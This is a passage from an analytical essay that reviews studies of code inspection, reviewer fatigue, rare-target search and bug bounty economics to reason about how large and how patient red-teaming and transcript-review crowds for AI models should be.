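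One study simulated experiments comparing teams of two with teams of four, using the abilities of real designers. With five teams of each size, the experiment detected the difference 58% of the time. With ten, it did so 96% of the time, but a real experiment of that size would need 60 professionals. The difference is harder to detect when reviewers are skilled. Going from two reviewers to four raises the share of defects found from 19% to 34% if each reviewer finds 10%, but only from 99% to 99.99% if each finds 90%.

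The more useful question is when an extra reviewer stops being worth the money. To answer it, Boodoo and colleagues had 16 professional designers work alone through 18 pages of design diagrams for a shop's sales system, which contained 19 known defects. The researchers then combined the individual results into every possible team of between two and 15 people. They measured what each team saved compared with leaving all the defects for later stages such as testing:

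saving = share of defects found × (1 − cost per defect now ÷ cost per defect later)

If a team found 60% of the defects, each with a fifth of the effort it would take to find and fix later, it would save 48% of the later effort. Adding people raises the share of defects found but lowers the average saving per defect, because each new defect takes more effort to find. The best team size depends on how much more effort it takes to find and fix a defect later than it takes one designer to find it now. The table gives some of the results, leaving out the effort of fixing defects found in the inspection.

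| Later cost compared with finding a defect now | Best team size, no meeting | Best team size, two-hour meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 | 2 |
| 5 times | 8 | 5 |
| 8 times | 13 | 9 |
| 11 times | 15 | 15 |

Boodoo and colleagues tested teams of at most fifteen, so the true optimum in the last row may be higher. They conclude that the common advice to use two reviewers, which Porter and colleagues also gave, is far from optimal for this kind of document. Their calculation assumes that meetings neither uncover new defects nor lose ones that reviewers have already found. If meetings at Lucent did suppress true defects in larger teams, each recommendation may be right for its own setting.

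If a defect costs five times as much later, and there are no meetings or repair costs, another reviewer is worth adding as long as they would find at least a fifth as many new defects as a lone reviewer finds in total. For identical reviewers who each find 20% of the defects, this rule gives a team of eight, which matches the table.

Under this rule, uneven difficulty also changes the best crowd size. When later defects cost five times as much, the best team has five people in the earlier uniform case and three in the mixed case, because the easy defects run out so soon. When they cost 100 times as much, the best team has 13 people in the uniform case and 42 in the mixed case, because many hard defects remain and each is now worth a long search. A developer who expects a universal jailbreak to be very costly after release therefore has a good reason to pay for a much larger crowd than any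 software team would use, even though most of its members will find nothing new.

Adding different kinds of reviewer can achieve the same result more cheaply. *Investigating the defect detection effectiveness and cost benefit of nominal inspection teams* (Biffl and Halling, 2003) used experimental data and a probabilistic model to study teams whose members never communicate, which is roughly how contest entrants work when they don't share tips. Teams that used a mixture of reading techniques found considerably more defects than teams in which everybody used the single best technique. Above a certain team size, choosing the right mixture mattered more than adding another inspector. The cost of the defects the newest inspector found also rose proportionally faster than total effort.

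This fits the blind-spot explanation. A second person using the same technique has mostly the same chance of finding each defect as the first, while a different technique may make some hard defects easy to find. It also supports giving red-teamers different assignments. However, the inspectors were reading documents, so we shouldn't expect the same team sizes to carry over to models.

### What happens in real projects

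Field studies cover far more code than any experiment, but they compare projects or files that differ in many other ways. The largest one here, *Large-Scale Analysis of Modern Code Review Practices and Software Security* (Thompson, 2017), examined 2,881 open-source projects on GitHub. Together the projects had about 464,000 reported issues, too many to read, so Thompson trained a neural network to estimate what share of each project's issues concerned security.

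Projects that merged ten more changes without review had 3% more issues overall and 1.7% more security bugs, after Thompson controlled for factors including project size, age, popularity and number of contributors. The number of people who commented on a typical change was not significantly related to either. Projects with more comments on specific lines of code had fewer issues overall, but not fewer security bugs.

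In at least three-quarters of the projects, a typical change attracted no more than one commenter. Too few projects had three or four regular reviewers for the study to show much about what a fourth one adds. The similarity to the result at Lucent, where the first reviewers mattered and later ones did not, may therefore be superficial.

To get better evidence of cause and effect, Thompson also compared 144 projects that had suddenly started reviewing most of their changes with 1,576 that had continued to review few or none. Starting to review seemed to reduce security issues in projects that already had many of them, but it may have increased the total number of issues reported. The study wasn't randomized, and projects that adopted review may have been changing in other ways at the same time. The comparison also concerns whether changes are reviewed at all, so it helps estimate what the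 first reviewer adds but not what later reviewers add.

Other field studies appear to show that code gets worse when more people work on it. Meneely and Williams (2009) tested Raymond's claim by comparing known vulnerabilities in the core of a version of the Linux operating system with records of who had worked on each file. Files that many developers had changed were more likely to be vulnerable.

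These developers were writing code, however, so each of them could introduce defects as well as notice them. Central and complicated files also have more developers, more mistakes and probably more people searching them for vulnerabilities. A red-teamer who only questions a model can't add a flaw to it, so the result is not a reason to keep red-teaming crowds small.

A later study of the Chromium browser by Meneely and others, which Thompson summarises, did count reviewers. Files that later turned out to be vulnerable had received more reviews from more people, but fewer of those people had experience with security. Reviewers may take less care when they expect somebody else to catch the problem, or developers may ask for more reviewers when a change looks risky. Thompson found no such pattern across GitHub projects, but compared whole projects rather than individual files.

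These correlations can't settle how much an extra reviewer adds, because nobody chose the number of reviewers independently of the code. The experiments are small but provide better evidence. They suggest that a second reviewer is clearly worthwhile and that pooling many separate searches finds much more than one search, though less than the basic formula predicts.

### More people or more time?

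Mäntylä's *More Testers* treats the number of people and the time they spend as the two critical choices for any testing task. An organiser with a fixed budget can pay for many short searches or a few long ones, and the formula shows what that choice depends on.

Suppose a reviewer has a 30% chance of finding a defect in each hour of searching, however long they have already spent. The chance of finding it then depends only on the total hours searched, so one person working for four hours has a 76% chance, the same as four people working for an hour each.

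Learning time shifts this balance towards fewer people, because newcomers can't find anything until they learn how the system works. If some people can't recognise a defect, it helps to have more people, since extra hours won't help those individuals find it. The next table shows different ways to divide eight hours of paid work, assuming that each person spends the first hour learning. The last column also assumes that only half of all people can recognise the defect.

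| People | Hours each | Everybody could recognise it | Half could recognise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 92% | 46% |
| 2 | 4 | 88% | 55% |
| 4 | 2 | 76% | 48% |
| 8 | 1 | 0% | 0% |

If everyone can recognise the defect, one person working all day is best. If only half can, two people are better, even though the second must also spend an hour learning the system. The best number is higher if fewer people can recognise the defect or if the system takes less time to learn. This favours large crowds for chatbots, which anyone can start questioning at once, and smaller, more patient groups for complicated agents.

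Some evidence from real inspections suggests that a smaller team can make up for having fewer people by spending more time. Boodoo and colleagues cite Weller's finding that teams of three who prepared slowly seemed to do as well as teams of four who prepared quickly. At Lucent, reviewers who prepared longer found more defects, but the correlation was weak (0.26), and Porter and colleagues note that finding defects itself takes time. The calculation in the table also favors the lone reviewer, because it assumes that the eighth hour of work is as productive as the second.

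## Do reviewers miss more as they tire?

Fagan advised inspection teams to stop after two hours, but the evidence is harder to interpret than his advice suggests because people use "fatigue" for several different problems. One is working for too long. But even a fresh reviewer can miss defects by reading too quickly, having to keep too much of a program in mind at once, or no longer expecting to find anything because problems are so rare. A break helps reviewers who have worked too long, but not those who have to rush to meet a quota.

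To show that tiredness itself causes misses, researchers would have to plant the same defects early in some reviewers' sessions and late in others', assign reviewers to the two groups at random, and make sure both groups spend the same amount of time on the code. Few code review studies come close to this.

### Where the one-hour limit comes from

Programmers often hear that they should review at most 400 lines of code at once and stop after an hour. Much of this advice comes from a study at Cisco. Smart Bear Software, which sold the review tool Cisco was using, ran the study and summarised it in an article for CM Crossroads. Over ten months ending in 2006, 50 developers on three continents did 2,500 reviews, covering every change to a teleconferencing product.

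Reviewers logged each defect in the tool, and Smart Bear divided the number of logged defects by the number of lines under review. The result dropped sharply in reviews of more than 200 lines, which the article attributes to reviewers becoming less effective. Nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so the share that reviewers caught can't be calculated, and large changes may have had fewer defects per line.

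A low defect count can mean good code as well as poor reviewing. In about 15% of the reviews in the same study, the author had annotated the code beforehand, and the reviewers found hardly any defects. Smart Bear read 300 of these reviews and concluded that the authors had caught their own mistakes while preparing. Elsewhere in the study, it took a low count as a sign of poor reviewing.

Reading speed could also explain the pattern. According to the article, reviewers can expect to find about 15 defects an hour, and more only in very small reviews. Conley, a blogger who discussed the study's findings, was troubled by this steady rate and pointed out that it would mean fewer defects found per line in a large review. At 15 defects an hour, someone who reads 300 lines an hour finds 50 defects per thousand lines, and someone who reads 600 finds 25. If reviewers read large changes faster, they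 will find fewer defects per line even if they aren't tired.

The one-hour limit has the weakest support. The article derives it from the other two limits, which are 400 lines per review and 400 lines an hour. But it doesn't follow from them, because someone who reads 200 lines an hour could review for two hours without breaking either limit. The article adds that concentration generally declines after 60 to 90 minutes, but gives no figures on how detection changed during a review.

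### Reading speed

There is better evidence that speed matters. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246. The developers had followed the personal software process, in which they review their own work and record how long they take and which defects they find. Those who reviewed at 200 lines an hour or slower, half the pace Smart Bear would allow, found more than half of the defects in code and nearly two-thirds of those in designs. Speed still made a significant difference after Kemerer and Paulk accounted for each developer's ability.

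Nobody assigned these developers a speed, so other differences between slow and fast reviews may explain part of the result. Tired people may also read faster because they want to finish, which would be one way tiredness makes them miss more. Either way, paying people per transcript to read model outputs encourages them to read quickly, and they will probably miss more.

### The last file in the list

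Review tools usually list the changed files in alphabetical order, and most people start at the top. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether a defect is easier to miss in the last file than in the first. They planted two defects in a change of five short files, which 106 participants reviewed without knowing about the defects. They randomly chose which defective file came first and which came last.

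One defect was a condition that left out a case described in the documentation. When its file came first, 34 of 56 people found it (61%), compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last. The detection rate fell by about two-fifths, although the paper reports the change as 64% lower odds. The other defect was a missing "break" statement, a common mistake that makes a program run on into the next instruction. It was found by 52% of people when its file came first and 43% when it came last, a much smaller difference that could easily be chance.

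Fregnan and colleagues suggest that one defect took more thought to find than the other. A reviewer can recognise a missing "break" as a familiar pattern, but has to compare the code with its documentation to notice the missing case. Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. About three-quarters said afterwards that a file's position had made no difference to them.

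The random draw makes this good evidence that position causes misses, but it doesn't show that tiredness is the reason. The whole change was under 320 lines, within the Cisco limit. People may have spent less time on the last file because they were ready to leave or had already found something.

The pattern is much weaker in real projects. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) examined about 330,000 changes in 182 open-source projects and checked whether the next change to each file was a bug fix. The next change was a bug fix for 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of files in thirtieth. Even this small difference may have little to do with order. Only very large changes have a thirtieth file, so the comparison mixes position with size, and alphabetical order tends to put particular kinds of file late. The researchers also identified bug fixes by words such as "fix"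 and "error" in developers' notes, which is a loose definition, as the rate of nearly 60% suggests.

Forbidden behaviours near the end of a contest's list may also get less testing if entrants start at the top and stop when they lose patience. Organisers could easily guard against this by shuffling the list for each entrant.

### Large changes and an extra half-hour

Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli came closest to testing tiredness in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*. Fifty developers, nearly all professionals, reviewed a small change and then two much larger ones, all with planted defects. They took a median of 84 minutes. On average they found 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% of those in the large ones.

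Some of this gap could exist because the large changes contained harder defects. The researchers therefore also compared how often developers caught one kind of mistake, passing two values to a function in the wrong order. In the small change, 38 of the 50 developers caught it (76%). One of the large changes contained two such mistakes, and about a third of developers caught each one.

The small change always came first, so these figures combine the effect of size with the effect of time spent reviewing. The order of the two large changes varied, which helps to separate the two effects. Among the 25 developers who saw the large change with the swapped values second, nine caught one of the values and eight caught the other. Among the 25 who saw it last, after roughly another half-hour of reviewing, ten caught the first and eight caught the second. The size of the change made a large difference,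 but the extra half-hour had no effect detectable in groups this small.

Developers found fewer defects in their final review than in the one before, 3.0 on average compared with 3.7. But they also spent less time on it, 21 minutes compared with 30, so they found slightly more per minute. People tend to find the easiest defects first, which would raise the rate in any short review. Even so, it seems more likely that developers wanted to finish than that they had become worse at spotting defects. Review time fell less among developers who took part in a quiet room at their own company than among those who took part online. The number of defects people found was almost unrelated to how many hours they had already worked that day.

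These results come only from people who finished the experiment. Another 37 dropped out during one of the large reviews, and they may have tired most easily. The experiment also lasted only an hour and a half, so it is weak evidence about a full day of reviewing.

Baum and colleagues also measured **working memory**, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Developers with more of it were somewhat better at finding defects that they could spot only by considering several parts of the code together (a correlation of 0.24). It made no difference for other defects. Someone reading a long record of an AI agent's work faces a similar difficulty when an action looks harmful only to a reader who remembers an instruction from many pages earlier.

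If large changes cause reviewers to miss defects by overloading them, they should affect reviewers with the least working memory most. The experiment found no significant evidence of this. Baum and colleagues could not tell whether the size of the changes had overwhelmed the developers or discouraged them from making the effort.

### Experienced reviewers who missed more

*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) compared 516 reviews that caught a security flaw with 374 that missed one, all from Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system. Reviewers were more likely to miss a flaw when the change was spread over more directories and when they had done more reviews in the past. This seems at first to show fatigue in everyday work.

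The study suggests that frequent reviewers may become less careful, and it advises managers to watch for "review fatigue". It also offers two other explanations. People with many reviews to do may have less time for each, and finding security flaws may take a skill that ordinary reviewing doesn't teach. The study counted all the reviews a person had ever done on the project, not those done that day or week, so it can't show whether anyone was tired.

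The kind of flaw also mattered. Reviewers caught all 53 uses of functions known to be dangerous, which a reader can spot in a line or two, but only nine of 81 failures to check a user's input properly. The researchers found the caught flaws by searching review comments and the missed ones by searching a bug tracker, so these aren't true detection rates. The pattern still fits the experiments, in which reviewers had the most trouble with defects they had to reason about.

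### Why people miss rare things

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they are fresh and have plenty of time. In laboratory studies of visual search, people look through a series of images for a target, such as a weapon in a suitcase, that is present in only some of them. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the **prevalence effect**. Radiologists and airport screeners show it too, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

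*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading explanation of the effect. Searchers decide how much evidence is enough to call something a target and how long to look before giving up. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence and may give up sooner, but their ability to tell targets from other things hardly changes.

A calculation shows why demanding more evidence can seem sensible. Suppose someone reads 10,000 model outputs, 100 of them harmful. The miss rates in the table come from Wolfe's experiment. The false-alarm rates are hypothetical, chosen so that the reader is equally good at telling harmful outputs from harmless ones in both columns.

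| | Quick to flag | Slow to flag |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs missed | 7% | 30% |
| Harmless outputs flagged | 5% | 0.5% |
| Harmful outputs caught | 93 | 70 |
| False alarms | 495 | 50 |
| Share of flags that are right | 16% | 58% |

Researchers measure ability in such tasks with a quantity called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of targets caught) − z(share of non-targets flagged)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. d′ is about 3.1 in both columns. In the first column, five out of six of the reader's alarms are false. After being corrected often enough, most people would become more cautious about raising alarms, and would then miss another 23 harmful outputs.

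In the studies Caruso and colleagues review, people who learned after each answer whether they had been right became more reluctant to report rare targets. Without feedback, this reluctance was weaker or absent. In some sorting tasks, people without feedback instead began to count milder examples as clear ones became scarce.

### Reading model outputs in bulk

Most of what a widely used model produces is harmless, so people doing distributed behavioural review are looking for rare targets, which people tend to miss. The visual search results suggest that paid readers who hear about every false alarm may stop reporting borderline cases, while volunteers who never get a reply may start reporting trivial ones. Those trivial reports would add to the load on staff who may already be exhausted.

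This remains a prediction because there is little direct evidence from people reading model transcripts. The human audits of models described earlier did not measure whether accuracy fell as the auditors read more or as problems became rarer. Transcripts also differ from images such as X-rays, which a person can search in seconds. A long conversation takes minutes to read and may be harmful only as a whole.

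The prevalence effect should matter less to contest entrants, who are trying to cause failures and usually know what they are looking for, than to anyone who reads the records afterwards.

An automated auditor can help readers by picking out the most concerning transcripts first, as in Anthropic's audit rehearsal, so that problems are less rare in what they read. But people then never see what the auditor misses, so they should also read some transcripts chosen at random.

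Organisers could also plant known failures among the outputs, but the evidence that this improves detection is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tested seven remedies and only one helped people find more rare targets. That remedy inserted short runs in which targets were common and searchers received feedback, but it also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known cases into a breast-screening task did not improve detection beyond having two people screen each image. Planted failures would still help measure how much readers miss, as seeded defects do in code.

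Another option is to have two people read each transcript, but the results for this also conflict. Kunar and colleagues cite experiments in which double reading reduced the prevalence effect, while Wolfe found that having two searchers work together did not help. Two readers who have both come to expect nothing will miss some of the same problems, so the second may add less than the basic formula predicts.

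### What red-teaming demands of people

Red-teamers seek out material that most people would rather avoid, so their work may be hard in ways that reviewing code is not. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, who are commonly stereotyped as less able. Each spent up to 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot to express that stereotype. Together they made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful.

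Afterwards, the 20 participants rated the workload on scales from 1 to 10. Effort averaged 8.4, mental demand 7.0, frustration 5.8 and time pressure 5.5. Distress and negative feelings each rose by about one standard deviation during the task. Participants also came to believe that others saw their group less favorably, although their own self-esteem did not change significantly. Five had reactions that worried the researchers enough to recommend follow-up support.

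Yet 14 of the 20 said that 45 minutes was too short and were disappointed to stop. Only one asked to finish early. Most had struggled at first and improved after their first success, so over this period practice seems to have outweighed any tiredness, despite the high effort score. Their eagerness to continue doesn't mean that the work was harmless, and an organiser who relies on volunteers to stop when they have had enough could miss people who are engrossed and upset at the same time.

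The study had no comparison group doing an ordinary task with a chatbot, so we can't tell how much of the workload was specific to red-teaming. The participants were attacking a prejudice against themselves, which is probably more upsetting than tricking an agent into sending the wrong email. But the researchers had screened out seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, and they offered a guided meditation after the task, so less careful organisers might see worse results.

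Little is known about how repeated exposure to harmful material affects red-teamers. Kim and colleagues cite work that has begun to document moral injury among them, meaning lasting distress from taking part in something that violates one's values, but say systematic research is still limited. A single session can't show whether people get used to the material over weeks or whether the distress builds up.

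### Tired or no longer interested?

People also do worse when a task stops seeming worthwhile, which is easy to mistake for tiredness. Fagan observed that inspectors recovered after doing different work for a while. This fits both explanations, since a change of task can relieve boredom as well as provide rest.

Experiments show that motivation can change how often people miss rare targets, even with no change in rest. Kunar and colleagues had people with no medical training search mammograms for cancers. Those who first read about the medical importance of the task missed fewer. In another of their experiments, people who were falsely told they were missing about 40% of cancers, twice the usual rate, also missed fewer but raised more false alarms. The researchers also cite evidence that professional mammogram readers may not get worse over a session as laboratory volunteers do, perhaps because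 the work matters to them.

In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people also found rare targets faster and more accurately when monetary rewards differed between targets than when they were all equal. But a target's frequency affected their performance more than its reward did. By analogy, a large prize for a rare kind of failure should draw more attention to it, but may not fully make up for hours of finding nothing.

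Contest records could help distinguish tiredness from loss of interest. A tired entrant who keeps going should succeed less often per attempt late in a session and recover by the next day. An entrant who has lost interest should make fewer attempts or move to another target, but succeed just as often on new problems. The developers in Baum's experiment resembled entrants who had lost interest, since their reviewing time fell more than the number of defects they found. A fall in bounty reports over several months could also reflect poorer rewards, in which case longer breaks would not reverse it.

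## Do software bug bounties run out of bugs?

People in a bug bounty choose when to start and stop, and the software changes while they search, whereas reviewers in an experiment search fixed code for as long as the researchers ask. A drop in bounty reports may therefore mean that the bugs are running out or that people have left. This makes bounties messier evidence than experiments, but they involve far larger crowds and resemble red-teaming more closely than code inspections do.

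In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) tested Raymond's claim on 35 public programmes run through HackerOne, a company that hosts bounties for other organisations. They collected records of every reward the programmes had paid up to February 2016 and fitted three curves to them. In the table, h is the number of researchers in a programme, t is the number of weeks since its launch, and k is the number of rewards one person received from one programme.

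| Quantity | Fitted curve | What the curve implies |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs found in a programme | h^1.10 | Twice the researchers find 2.1 times the bugs |
| Bugs found per week | t^−0.40 | Week 52 brings a fifth as many as week 1 |
| People who reach their kth reward | k^−1.85 | Of 100 people with one reward, 28 get a second and one or two get a tenth |

The programmes varied a good deal around these curves. Twitter received bug reports at an almost constant rate, while reports to VKontakte, a Russian social network, peaked months after its programme launched.

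### How each person can run dry while the total grows

The first and third rows are compatible because new recruits can keep the crowd's total rising even though each person soon stops finding bugs. Suppose each researcher finds four bugs in their first month, two in their second, one in their third and none after that. If ten new people join every month, the programme receives 40 bugs in the first month, 60 in the second and 70 in every later month. If recruitment stops, the monthly total falls to 30, then 10, then zero.

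This only works if newcomers find bugs that the others missed. Maillart and colleagues think they do because, as Raymond argued, people differ. But they also think that people can't easily change their skills and habits of mind, so each person struggles to find more bugs after using up the ones they are suited to finding.

The steep individual curve, however, shows how many people reach a tenth reward, not how hard the tenth bug is to find for someone who has already found nine. On the same curve, 28% of people with one reward earn a second, but 82% of people with nine earn a tenth. Most people leave a programme early, and a few keep finding bugs for a long time.

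Some of those who leave have probably run out of ideas, but others may have better options. Later bugs paid more on average, but very few people reached them. Maillart and colleagues therefore calculated that the expected payoff falls for people who persist with one programme and rises for those who search across many. The calculation leaves out the main burden on researchers, the time they spend searching, because Maillart and colleagues had no data on it.

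### Does a bigger crowd find more per person?

An exponent of 1.10 suggests that the hundredth researcher adds about a quarter more than the tenth. That can't happen if people search a fixed stock of bugs independently, because under the detection formula, each newcomer adds less than the one before. Maillart and colleagues compare the result to open-source projects, where one contribution can set off a burst of others, but there are also more ordinary explanations.

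The headcount probably leaves out everybody who found nothing, because the data are records of rewards. Imagine a small programme where 20 people search and ten of them find 30 bugs, and a large one where 400 people search and 100 of them find 380. Counting only the people who found bugs, the large programme had ten times as many people and almost 13 times as many bugs. But it had 20 times as many people searching. Unsuccessful searchers are common, at least at Google, where the vast majority of people who submit a first report never turn out to have found a bug, according to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025).

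Chance could also produce some of the effect. A few researchers find dozens of bugs each, and a small crowd will usually not include one of them. If finds followed the distribution that Maillart and colleagues fitted, a typical researcher would find one or two bugs, but the average across a very large crowd would be about 2.6. Large programmes would then tend to show more bugs per researcher even if researchers didn't help each other.

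The most serious problem is that programmes with more bugs attract more people. Suppose one company offers a small website with 40 bugs and another offers a huge product with 500. Ten people search the website and find 30 bugs, while 100 people search the product and find 380. A power law fitted to those two points has an exponent of 1.10. But if another 90 people joined the first programme, they could find at most ten more bugs. Comparing programmes is therefore almost no help in estimating how many more bugs extra people would find in any one of them.

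Some evidence suggests that programmes do differ in this way. Maillart and colleagues found that organisations with more web traffic and higher bounties received more reports. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, analysed a larger set of HackerOne's own records, with over 50,000 valid reports. They found that a company's revenue and number of Twitter followers made almost no practical difference to how many reports it received. Their model explained less than 4% of the variation in reports, but 39% once they gave each programme its own fixed baseline. Lasting differences between programmes therefore matter a lot. One obvious candidate is how much code is open to attack, which they could not measure.

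The super-linear result could therefore hold even if returns diminish steeply within each of the 35 programmes. A platform could test whether they do by inviting extra researchers to randomly chosen programmes and comparing the bugs found there with those found in the other programmes.

### Fewer bugs or fewer people looking?

The decline after launch is better established than the effect of crowd size. In Sridhar and Ng's data, programmes at the 75th percentile for age received 2.6 fewer valid reports a month than those at the 25th, a large difference when the median programme received four. IMDEA Software (2016) also reports falling numbers at many organisations on HackerOne, in a summary of a talk about earlier work by some of the same researchers as the Maillart study.

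Sridhar and Ng attribute the decline to easy bugs running out, but competition for researchers could also contribute. Maillart and colleagues found that for each additional programme launched in a month, existing programmes received about 1.2 fewer reports each that month. They found that younger programmes suffered most, although they had expected older ones to.

Sridhar and Ng, one of whom worked for HackerOne, found no significant effect of new programmes. They argue that the earlier result may suffer from reverse causation, since companies might sign up when they see existing programmes doing well. Reverse causation is a fair concern, but it would make launches coincide with more reports, so it can't easily explain why Maillart and colleagues found fewer. A simpler possibility is that both studies are right about their own period, because HackerOne had grown so much by the later one that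 one more launch hardly mattered.

### What higher rewards buy

If people leave because the remaining bugs are not worth the effort, paying more should bring some of them back. Sridhar and Ng estimated an elasticity of supply of 0.1 to 0.2 for a typical programme, which means that paying 10% more would bring only 1% to 2% more valid reports. They think this estimate may be too low because they could not account for how serious the bugs were.

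Google's experience suggests that they were right to worry. In July 2024, Google raised its maximum reward for bugs in its most sensitive products from $31,337 to $101,010, but left the reward for the least sensitive ones unchanged. Wang and colleagues, most of them at Google, compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. The average payment per bug rose by 177%, and the number of bugs rose by 37%, from 35 to 48 a month. That gives an overall elasticity of 0.2, similar to HackerOne's.

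Reports of bugs in the most valuable tier rose far more, from about one every three months to more than three a month, an elasticity of about 7. That estimate rests on so few bugs that the true elasticity could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 32. Reports that Google's staff marked as exceptionally good tripled, from 1.5 to 4.7 a month.

This was not a randomized experiment, and Google also launched a separate programme for its cloud products that October. Excluding cloud bugs eliminates the overall rise but not the rise in top-tier bugs. Two Google programmes that had not changed their rewards showed no significant increase in total or top-tier bugs. The most likely explanation is that researchers were already finding most of the easy bugs they could, but serious bugs remained that few people would look for at the old rewards.

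*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) notes that Google paid out more than $17 million across its bounty programmes in 2025, a record and over 40% more than in 2024. Part of that rise must come from the higher rewards, but it is hard to reconcile with Google running out of bugs to buy.

### A few people find a large share

After Google raised its rewards, the number of people submitting a first report each month stayed about the same, but the newcomers included a small group who found far more bugs than earlier recruits had. Researchers already in the programme also turned towards the most valuable bugs. Wang and colleagues suggest that professionals seek out the highest rewards, whereas most participants come across a bug while using a product and will report it for any reasonable sum.

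Other programmes are similarly uneven. Sridhar and Ng cite a figure that the top 7% of hackers on HackerOne make nearly 40% of valid submissions. The distribution that Maillart and colleagues fitted to individual programmes implies that the top 7% make 36% of finds. *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities* (2018) also found a large gap in productivity between hackers on another platform, Open Bug Bounty. Ruohonen and Allodi, who wrote it, think that knowledge and automated tools probably explain the gap.

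The best performers are very valuable, as Reviewer F was at Lucent. But the other 93% make about 60% of the valid submissions, so a company that kept only the best performers would lose most of its valid submissions unless those who remained found the same bugs.

### How often two people find the same bug

If few bugs are left, researchers should keep reporting the same ones, so overlap between their reports is a more direct test of whether bugs are running out. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) measured this overlap in about 25,000 security reports for Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome, and 6,000 for Firefox. It separated flaws in stable releases, which the public uses, from those in development releases, which mainly testers use.

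| Release | Flaws that somebody else also reported | Outside reporters | Average days to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium, stable | 8.6% | 1,297 | 81 |
| Chromium, development | 4.3% | 198 | 12 |
| Firefox, stable | 9.3% | 413 | 74 |
| Firefox, development | 12.4% | 285 | 103 |

Around nine in ten flaws had only one finder, which suggests that the crowds were far from finding them all. The true rate of rediscovery is probably higher, though, because nobody can find a flaw again once the company fixes it. Bounties also typically pay only the first person to report a flaw, so some people who suspect they are too late may not report it. Chromium's development releases have the lowest rate partly because researchers had just 12 days, on average, to repeat a discovery.

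Many more people search stable releases than pre-release versions, but rediscovery does not rise to match. Atefi and colleagues conclude that flaws are harder to find in stable releases. Testers seem to catch many of the easy flaws before the public release.

The timing of second reports also suggests that some flaws are easy to find and others are hard. Second reports cluster in the first few days after the original report, then continue at a low rate for months. Atefi and colleagues infer that people find a limited pool of flaws quickly, while others may stay hidden for a long time. This resembles the earlier example in which half the defects were easy and half were hard. However, some of the clustering may be because several people examine the same new code as soon as it appears.

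Critical flaws were rediscovered more often than most, which the researchers attributed partly to the larger rewards. A large prize for one kind of failure can therefore lead to more duplicate reports as well as more discoveries.

Insiders and outsiders overlapped less in what they found than two random members of the same crowd might. *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (Sivagnanam, Atefi and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of Chromium alone, compared flaws in stable releases that Google's staff had found by hand with those that outsiders had reported. Errors in handling blocks of memory made up 43% of the flaws staff found but only 22% of those from outsiders, who reported more flaws in the user interface. A company whose own testers have stopped finding flaws therefore still has reason to ask outsiders to look.

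### More of the same search

Automated testing shows what happens when the extra searchers are all identical. One form of it, fuzzing, runs a program on huge numbers of randomly generated inputs to find those that make it crash. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) analysed runs of two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, including 25 with known vulnerabilities.

They found that doubling the number of machines halved the time needed to find the same vulnerabilities again. With 512 machines instead of one, the time for the 25 programs fell from five hours and 40 minutes to under a minute. But finding each additional vulnerability in the same amount of time required multiplying the number of machines, so the number needed rose exponentially.

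The reason is that some bugs are much rarer than others. Suppose one input in 1,000 triggers the first bug, one in 10,000 the second and one in 100,000 the third. A fuzzer needs roughly 1,000 inputs to find the first bug, and each further bug takes ten times as many inputs as the one before. Böhme and Falk explain their results with the same detection formula that applies to reviewers, using inputs in place of people and giving each bug its own probability.

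Böhme and Falk estimated the results for 512 machines by dividing the times from recorded runs, rather than running that many machines. This assumes that machines share every discovery instantly and waste no effort on coordination, so real machines would need more computing to find the same bugs. The result also depends on how difficulty is distributed among the bugs, so it won't necessarily hold for every program.

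A crowd of people should do better than the fuzzer, because they don't all share the same blind spots. But one person repeating a favourite approach, or a team running many copies of one AI attacker with the same instructions, is in much the same position as the fuzzer.

### When a new kind of searcher arrives

Firefox is a good test of what a long period without bug reports means, since outsiders and staff had searched it for many years. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in it in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla, Firefox's developer, rated as high severity. Soon afterwards, an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, found 271, including 180 that Mozilla rated as high severity. Pesoli and colleagues report that Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs from all sources in April 2026. For comparison, the records collected by Atefi and colleagues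 contain about 450 distinct flaws a year between 2012 and 2022, although the two counts may follow different rules.

Mozilla was surprised too, saying in a statement quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) that even one such bug in such a well-defended target would have been a red alert in 2025. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* calls the number of hidden security bugs unprecedented.

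The jump from 22 to 271 does not measure the difference between the two models, because Mozilla also built a system around the later one that generated test cases, ran many searches in parallel and removed duplicates. Hundreds of flaws were already in the software, and a different model with better tools found them.

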